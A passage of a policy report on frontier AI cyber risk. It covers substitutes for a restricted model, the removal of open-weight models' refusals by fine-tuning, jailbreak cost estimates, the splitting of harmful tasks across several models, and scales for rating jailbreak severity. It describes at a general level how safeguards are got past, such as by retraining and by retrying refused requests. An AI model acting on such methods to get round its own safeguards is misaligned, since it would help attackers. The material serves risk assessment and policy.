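Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks than on single questions. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave multi-step biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, and nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%. The researchers had to adapt the jailbreaks to this setting, and a skilled attacker might adapt them better. Still, a serious cyberattack also takes many steps, so the small reductions measured on single questions may not apply to it.

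### What a sound equivalence test would need

A convincing test needs tasks at several levels of difficulty, including some that only the strongest model is likely to solve. The UK's AISI ran open and closed models on 70 cyber tasks at four difficulty levels, with five attempts per task and the same limit on how much text each model could process. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level. This is much better evidence that the two models are equally capable than if both had found the same few simple flaws, although each task tests a fairly narrow skill.

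Equal effort is harder to define. ExploitGym's two-hour limit favours fast models, and Lee and Brumley note that some models took about eight times as many turns as others in that time. A limit on turns avoids this problem but doesn't account for cost. Results also depend on tools and instructions. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders during the task, the number of vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. A fair test would try several set-ups and use the best one for each model, since an attacker could do the same.

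Testers should also run each model repeatedly and report its success rate. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time, so a few failures don't show that it lacks the ability. Saying that a model "could" produce an exploit might mean that it succeeded every time or once in 50 attempts. The exact version matters too. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, while AISI reports that a newer one did so in six.

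When researchers test how well models find flaws in code, they should include code with no known flaws and count the false alarms. They should also give every model the same amount of code to search and the same hints about where to look.

Anyone comparing Fable 5 with a weaker model would also have to check which model wrote the answer. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because of its fallback to that model. A test could therefore find the two equivalent when Opus 4.8 had written both answers.

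To settle what Amazon's technique could do, someone would need to use it on Fable 5 with code that contains difficult, previously unknown flaws, and give the same code to models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon nor the government has published such a test.

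## Open-weight models and other substitutes for a restricted model

An attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another if it can do the task, is available to the attacker, and has safeguards that are absent or easy to defeat. A model may therefore be a substitute for some tasks but not others. The open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, but even its successor, Kimi K3, could not take any of the 41 browser exploits in ExploitBench to the final stage.

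In June 2026 such an attacker could try open-weight models, hosted models from other developers, or the older Claude models that the order did not cover. Open-weight models are the easiest to misuse, because whoever runs one decides which safeguards it has, but they are some months behind the best hosted models.

### Removing an open-weight model's refusals

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Further training on examples of compliance teaches the model to answer requests it used to refuse. This takes far less effort than building a capable model, because the useful knowledge is already there from pre-training.

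Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, did this with a 70-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek. They scored how specific and convincing its answers to harmful requests were. The model refused almost every request at first and scored no more than 6%, but after the extra training it scored over 80%. High scores can mislead. Another version scored above 93% but had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. The researchers read answers from the version they reported and found that most were detailed, so removing refusals doesn't always damage a model.

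Resistance to jailbreak prompts offers little protection against this. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, and found that it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. But CAISI also pointed out that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Attackers may not need to remove an open model's safeguards to use it for cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. GLM-5.2 helped develop exploits in CAISI's tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

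Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone with a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, because they depend on the service that runs the model and only the training is part of the weights.

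The training does not seem to have achieved much either. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits what the two government institutes found with earlier open models.

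Z.ai can't fix this in copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of a hosted model can block a new jailbreak for every user at once, but a safer version of an open-weight model reaches only people who choose to install it, which an attacker has no reason to do.

### How many months open models are behind

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, which is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that performs about as well. If an open model from June matches a closed model from February, the lag is four months.

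UK AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI all published results in 2026 on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, so GLM-5.2's lag can be calculated from their release dates. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the agency's figure for DeepSeek. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall index and a separate cyber index. Barry used the cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to estimate GLM-5.3's lag.

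| Estimate from | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
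| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |

The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different things. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was new. On short tasks, V4-Pro matched a leading model from five months earlier. The institute had noticed a similar pattern in 2025, when open models were four months behind on a set of popular benchmarks and up to eight months behind on long tasks. It suggested that developers who are behind may concentrate on the popular benchmarks, or that long tasks may be harder for open models. Since a serious cyberattack is a long task, the larger figures are probably the better guide to how much capability an attacker loses by using an open model.

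It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's figure of four to seven months for the cyber lag is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps.

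On 26 June, two weeks into the controls on Fable 5, Uren (2026) argued, prematurely, that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyber tasks at the time, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. It was also behind Opus 4.8, which anyone could use.

All the named open models in the table are Chinese. Companies elsewhere also publish weights, including Mistral in France and Amazon, whose open-weight model is called Ergo. Attackers would therefore still have open models if Chinese companies stopped releasing theirs.

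The cyber estimates don't carry over to biology, as UK AISI notes about its own. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison. This makes the model easier to use but is weak evidence of how good its answers are.

### What the newest open models can do

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview on at least some tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises the result the same way. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. That gap is shorter than the six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, but exploit development is only one of the skills such an index covers.

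The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better. Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is a lenient standard, and in separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which could make it unreliable for attackers too.

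Progress has still been fast. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, could solve any scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the summer. Irregular also found Kimi K3 considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, because it kept track of the attack and recovered better from failed approaches.

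The most realistic test involved the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, often publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 studied these fixes in an offline test environment and tried to attack the version people were still using. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, the attacker could read files on a user's computer once the user opened a web page.

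Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also had to use a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They had presented the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

This is much stronger evidence of a usable substitute than the reproduction of Amazon's findings, because the target was a current, well-defended product. But the same team spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome and failed. Ament and colleagues don't take the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open models. Better prompts might have worked, and early benchmarks suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of task.

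### The price of jailbreaking a rival hosted model

Other developers' hosted models can be closer in capability to the restricted model than any open-weight model is. Their safeguards vary widely. The best comparison is FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026, which covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. FAR.AI then ran several hundred thousand prompts against the four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber or biology. This standard is looser than the one Anthropic used for its classifiers in January 2026, which required detailed answers to every question.

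For each model, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber alone, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

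The highest figure is more than 240 times Grok's $58. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, and some used components anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes.

The prices cover the search for a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools, not what an attacker would pay on a market. They also assume little effort from the attacker. For some models, expert work multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and does not regard the two stronger models as secure. The UK institute's testers, who had more access, did jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol.

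A model that is cheap to jailbreak may also be unable to do the job. A $24 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 doesn't help an attacker who needs an exploit that Grok can't write. But for a task that all four models can do, restricting Fable 5 would add very little to an attacker's costs. The remaining obstacle is detection. FAR.AI describes the attacker as racing to find a weak model before giving up or attracting the attention of security staff. Attackers run the risk of detection only with hosted models, since nobody monitors a private copy of GLM-5.3.

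### Older models from the same provider

During the June controls, Opus 4.8 was probably a better substitute for Fable 5 for cyber tasks than any open-weight model, given that CAISI rated it above GLM-5.2. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 was also easier to jailbreak for cyber requests than Fable 5. An attacker who already had an Anthropic account needed no new software or hardware to use it.

But the provider of an older hosted model can monitor its use and withdraw it. An attacker planning a project of several months might therefore prefer a weaker open model that nobody can take away.

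Some providers have also let customers train their own versions of older or smaller models, which creates some of the same problems as publishing the weights. Murphy and colleagues used these services to train away the refusals of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for customer training. Afterwards, all three scored over 80% for harmful help, about as badly as the open DeepSeek model. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, these companies could still intervene, and the researchers thought that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these particular attacks.

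### Using several models together

An attacker can divide a harmful project among several models instead of finding one that can do all of it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. The attacker uses a strong model with good safeguards for the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weaker model with poor safeguards for the easier parts that the strong one would refuse.

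In the crossword example, Cedar has no safeguards but can't solve the expert puzzle, while Oak could solve it but refuses. A user might give Cedar the puzzle and ask Oak an ordinary vocabulary question whenever Cedar got stuck, so Oak's developer would see only a few questions about words.

This makes substitution easier, because the open model no longer has to match the restricted one on every step. A restriction may also work where safeguards can't, because a hosted frontier model may help with part of an attack without being jailbroken, and cutting off access removes that help. But it also denies everyone else the same harmless answers. Monitoring is a weak defence here, since the provider of the strong model can't see what the attacker asked the other model.

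### What attackers choose

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the open-weight model GLM-5.2 for hacking. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. The article appeared nine days after the model's release, while Fable 5 was offline. The posts show interest in the model, but not that any attacks succeeded. They also suggest that some attackers find jailbreaking an open model easier than retraining it.

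In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers using both cheap open models and resold access to hosted ones. Resellers charge others to use their accounts, and the provider may never learn who the buyers are. Buyers can therefore get around identity checks and may reach a model that the provider would not have offered them. The trade also suggests that open models don't meet all of attackers' needs, because if they did, attackers would have less reason to pay for illicit access to a hosted model that its provider can monitor and cut off.

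Cost may be one reason to choose an open model. UK AISI compared the price of a long attempt at its simulated network attack, using the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Approximate cost of one attempt |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts help little if V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step, but they could be useful to someone trying simple attacks on thousands of poorly defended targets. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker may therefore be better off using the weaker model for tasks it can do, even when the stronger one is unrestricted.

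### Where substitutes fall short

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If it is four to seven months, an open-weight model with cyber ability similar to that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. This projection is rough because the lag varies between models and tests. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The benefit of this head start depends on how many of those flaws the software's owners fix in time.

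Hardware is a smaller obstacle to running open-weight models than their size suggests. GLM-5.3 Flash, a version of GLM-5.3 whose weights Z.ai has also published, has 320 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 160 gigabytes, far more memory than a gaming computer's graphics card has. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, nevertheless thinks that almost anyone with some savings could run it day and night. An attacker can also rent computing power or use a company that hosts open models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less.

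Skill and preparation matter more. Each Firefox attack cost $1,000, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic environment. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but a real one might not know how to set up such an experiment or have the money for it. This barrier will fall if someone shares a working set-up, because the next attacker would not have to repeat the research.

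Test conditions also make the models look more capable than they would be against a well-defended network. UK AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm. Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts suggests that it could break into small, weakly defended networks if it already had a foothold, as UK AISI and CAISI concluded. It is much weaker evidence that the model could break into a bank or a power company.

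How far open-weight models lag behind frontier models may depend partly on their developers' access to those frontier models. Moussouris wrote in July that Chinese developers had progressed faster partly by distilling US models, and that cutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inconvenienced them but did not slow them down. The restriction lasted eighteen days, which was probably too short to show whether it slowed them. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, a longer restriction could delay open-weight substitutes, unless the developers could learn as much from another hosted model.

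## Measuring a jailbreak against what is already available

How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on what an attacker could do without it. In July 2026 Anthropic included this comparison in a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, and versions of it also appear in US export law, a California statute and developers' own safety policies. They differ on what counts as already available, which changes how serious the Amazon finding looks.

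### Marginal and absolute risk

The absolute risk from a model is all the harm that people are likely to do with its help. The marginal risk is the part of that harm that they could not have done with the tools they already had. Suppose attackers using a jailbroken model would cause $50 million of damage in a year, and would cause $48 million with other tools if the model did not exist. The absolute risk is $50 million, and the marginal risk is $2 million, which is all the damage that taking the model away would prevent.

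The distinction became central to the debate over open-weight models in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, complained that research on misuse often failed to compare open models with what people could already do using search engines or existing software. They proposed six steps for a proper assessment:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
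2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with that risk.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to it.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

This method does not always favour releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Their judgement about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024, which were far worse at hacking than those of 2026. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also used marginal risk in a July 2024 report, which advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

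### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five bands: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times as serious, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

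A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
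| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill a working attack takes once the attacker knows the technique | Much skilled effort | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that takes great skill to run but produces work that impresses professional hackers would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. False alarms reduce capability gain because an attacker who has to sort good outputs from bad ones still supplies the expert judgement.

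If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. This explains the rule, since a gain of zero makes the whole product zero. In a plain sum, a well-known, easy jailbreak that helped nobody could still get a substantial score from the other three axes.

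Scorers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The technique has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- Developers cannot fix the jailbreak soon, because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- It combines with other known jailbreaks to create a materially worse risk.

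### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that many Java applications use to record their activity. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, when about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. Attackers could use it to steal data or install ransomware, among other things. Log4Shell has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

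In two of Anthropic's hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model of the time could do so, which makes the capability gain large. In the third case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Its behaviour is essentially the same as in the first two cases, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

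The 2021 cases also show why scorers need the power to raise a level. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability. But the draft allows a higher level for output such as a previously unknown flaw in a tenth of the world's digital assets.

Log4Shell is an unusually easy case for the scale because the flaw became less dangerous as it became better known. Its discovery led to a patch, which many owners of affected systems have installed. But the baseline can also change when defences have not improved. If a second AI model had learned to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone had patched it, a jailbreak of the first model would have offered no capability gain, but every vulnerable system would still have been exposed. A jailbreak would score zero on the CJS scale in both situations. Kapoor and colleagues' six steps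 would distinguish them because they cover existing defences as well as existing tools.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The following ratings apply the draft's criteria to the published accounts of Amazon's technique. They are unofficial interpretations, and a scorer who had read Amazon's paper might disagree with some of them.

| Axis | Evidence | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the one exploit demonstration | Zero |
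| Breadth | A request to fix code could apply to many programs, but the known results involve fairly simple flaws | Medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request is plain, but the researchers needed several manual steps to get test scripts | Medium |
| Discoverability | Researchers found it within days of launch, and the press has described it | High |

The zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the finding is rated CJS-0. The other three axes would otherwise have given it a noticeable score. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on Anthropic's own test of other models and on the assumption that those models belong in the baseline.

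Anthropic's 30 June announcement, as quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, explicitly counted "other, weaker AI models" as existing tools. The July draft lists scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail), public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". The last phrase presumably includes AI models, since the Log4Shell examples refer to other tools and models. If a scorer excluded AI models, the capability gain might rise from zero to low. It isn't known whether an ordinary scanner would have found the flaws the researchers planted in new code.

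A score of CJS-0 also reflects only what the technique has produced so far, so a careful scorer would probably treat it as provisional. If the technique worked on difficult, unknown flaws too, the capability gain could be high, and its score would rise towards the top of the scale.

The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. In the same July post, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Finding vulnerabilities is low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and high-risk otherwise. Developing exploits is high-risk whatever other models can do, and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block it. A jailbreak can therefore produce output in a high-risk category and still be given a severity of zero. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier description of the technique as reaching only the safety margin, unless the demonstration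 was too simple to count as exploit development.

### The CNAS and Frontier Model Forum proposals

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline:

- *Universality* is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains.
- *Depth* is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
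- *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach.
- *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth axis, unlocks resemble its capability gain axis, and diffusion covers much of the other two. Anthropic's scale has no axis for depth, which matters for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend it to longer agentic work. Anthropic's scale might reflect depth indirectly, as a larger capability gain or greater breadth, but a scorer could easily miss it.

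CNAS also doesn't set a score or a rule that ends the assessment at zero. It mainly proposes a government procedure in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. Responses would range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access. Under this procedure, government testers would have made the comparison that Anthropic made itself in June.

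The published exchange between the two sides contained little information that could be used to score the jailbreak. CNAS quotes Anthropic as describing a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which addresses universality but not the other axes. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The partner's credibility is a reason to believe that the jailbreak worked, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from it.

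In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS and covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond to the first three axes of Anthropic's July draft. The clearest change is that the proposal comes from a trade body, which can present a common scale with more authority than one developer drafting with its partners.

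Any of these scales could have the same problem as CVSS. Resilient Cyber explains that CVSS rates the severity of a flaw without considering whether attackers are using it or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method that considers such circumstances. The same jailbreak is likewise much more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot, but neither Anthropic's axes nor CNAS's include what the model has access to.

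### Foreign availability in export law

US export law has long had its own baseline test, called foreign availability. Under part 768 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an exporter can argue that a national security control is pointless because foreign buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere. The Commerce Department then considers whether a comparable item is actually available to the country concerned, from a non-US source, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The department compares the items' function, performance and other characteristics relevant to the reason for the control. The president can keep a control despite foreign availability if removing it would harm national security.

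This test and the CJS scale would treat Fable 5 differently. Most of the models that reproduced Amazon's results, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are American, so they would not count as foreign sources. Kimi K2.7 would count, because its developer is Chinese and anyone abroad can download it. But the department would have to compare Kimi K2.7 with Fable 5 as a whole, not just the few outputs in Amazon's report, and the two are not of comparable quality, based on the evidence from harder cyber tasks. Anthropic could therefore show that an attacker gained nothing from this jailbreak and still fail to show foreign availability.

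Part 768 also probably would not have helped Anthropic procedurally. It provides for a formal assessment of established national security controls, whereas the June order was an immediate letter to one company, issued on other grounds.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains a broader version of the same idea. In its statement of policy, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective at keeping those items from end users. When the government identifies emerging technologies to control, section 4817 requires it to consider their development abroad, the effect of controls on their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread. Commerce cited this section in the June letter. Neither provision bars the government from imposing a control when a substitute exists.

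### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a baseline that excludes other AI models. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

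The definition excludes risks from information a model produces if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. A developer can therefore leave dangerous instructions out of its assessment if they are in a public textbook, but not if they are available only from a rival's chatbot.

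This difference affects how the law would treat results like Amazon's. The publicly known vulnerabilities could fall within the exclusion because anyone can look them up, but the planted ones could not, even if eight other models found them. Amazon's results are far below the law's threshold for catastrophe, so this comparison concerns only the choice of baseline. The exclusion is also limited to information, so a model that carried out a devastating attack by itself would not be excluded merely because a textbook described the method.

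The different purposes of SB 53 and the CJS scale may justify their different baselines. A government deciding whether to block one model needs to know what attackers could still get from the others. A law meant to make every developer assess its own models would achieve little if developers could dismiss a risk because other models pose it too.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals release

Several developers reserved the right to consider their rivals' models when deciding how strict to be with their own. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises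 to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause in its 2025 versions. If a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would be adding little to the risk. It would then also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. Whether the company adopted the framework's protocols would depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones.

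Open-weight models can serve as the baseline for security too. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for a model safety framework that includes measures to stop people stealing unreleased weights, such as encryption and protection against insiders. These measures are required only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market. This exemption is easy to defend, since a thief would have little reason to steal a model worse than one anyone can download. A November revision by METR (2025) has a section on "similarly safe or safer models", a term from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code lets a developer test a model less if it can show that the model is about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed.

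Comparing a model with one that passed an assessment is safer than comparing it with whatever a rival has released, because it keeps the earlier standard in place. If the rival was careless, comparing against its model can lower the standard. The conditions in OpenAI's clause therefore matter, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

### When every release looks marginal

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator ignores any model that adds less than 20% to the damage attackers could do with the tools already available when it is released. If ten successive models each add 10%, the regulator never acts, but attackers can eventually do about 2.6 times as much damage as before (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59).

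The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep" and discusses a fixed baseline as the alternative. A regulator could compare every model with the tools available on a set date, such as January 2024. The tenth model in the example would then be 159% above the baseline and clearly exceed the threshold. The Forum considers the choice between fixed and moving baselines an open question.

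A fixed baseline eventually has the opposite fault. If it were set in early December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell would still count as severe today, even though it would no longer help anyone. As ordinary tools improved, almost every new model would cross the threshold, including weak ones that gave attackers nothing new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly says that cyber capabilities that are advanced today may become commonplace, and adds that any assessment has to weigh the benefits to defenders.

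Marginal risk is the right measure for a decision about one model once the earlier models are out. In the example, the first nine models already let attackers do about 2.4 times as much damage as before, and withdrawing the tenth will not undo that. But a government that considers each model separately will never face a decision about the whole series, even if it would have rejected the series as a whole. It could avoid this by using a moving baseline for urgent decisions about a particular jailbreak and tracking absolute risk separately, to decide how much to spend on defence and whether general rules need to be stricter.

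The baseline for cyberattacks is moving quickly. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that scored high for capability gain in June 2026 might score zero by early 2027. Its CJS rating would then fall even if no one had fixed the jailbreak or the software it could attack. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this, because it limits a scorer's discretion only within a single assessment.

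### When the least careful developer sets the baseline

A baseline that includes every available model is only as strict as the weakest safeguards among them. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes frontier AI in its subtitle as "only as safe as its weakest model". In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades on safety. If one of these companies releases a model that will help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a more careful company's model provides no capability gain.

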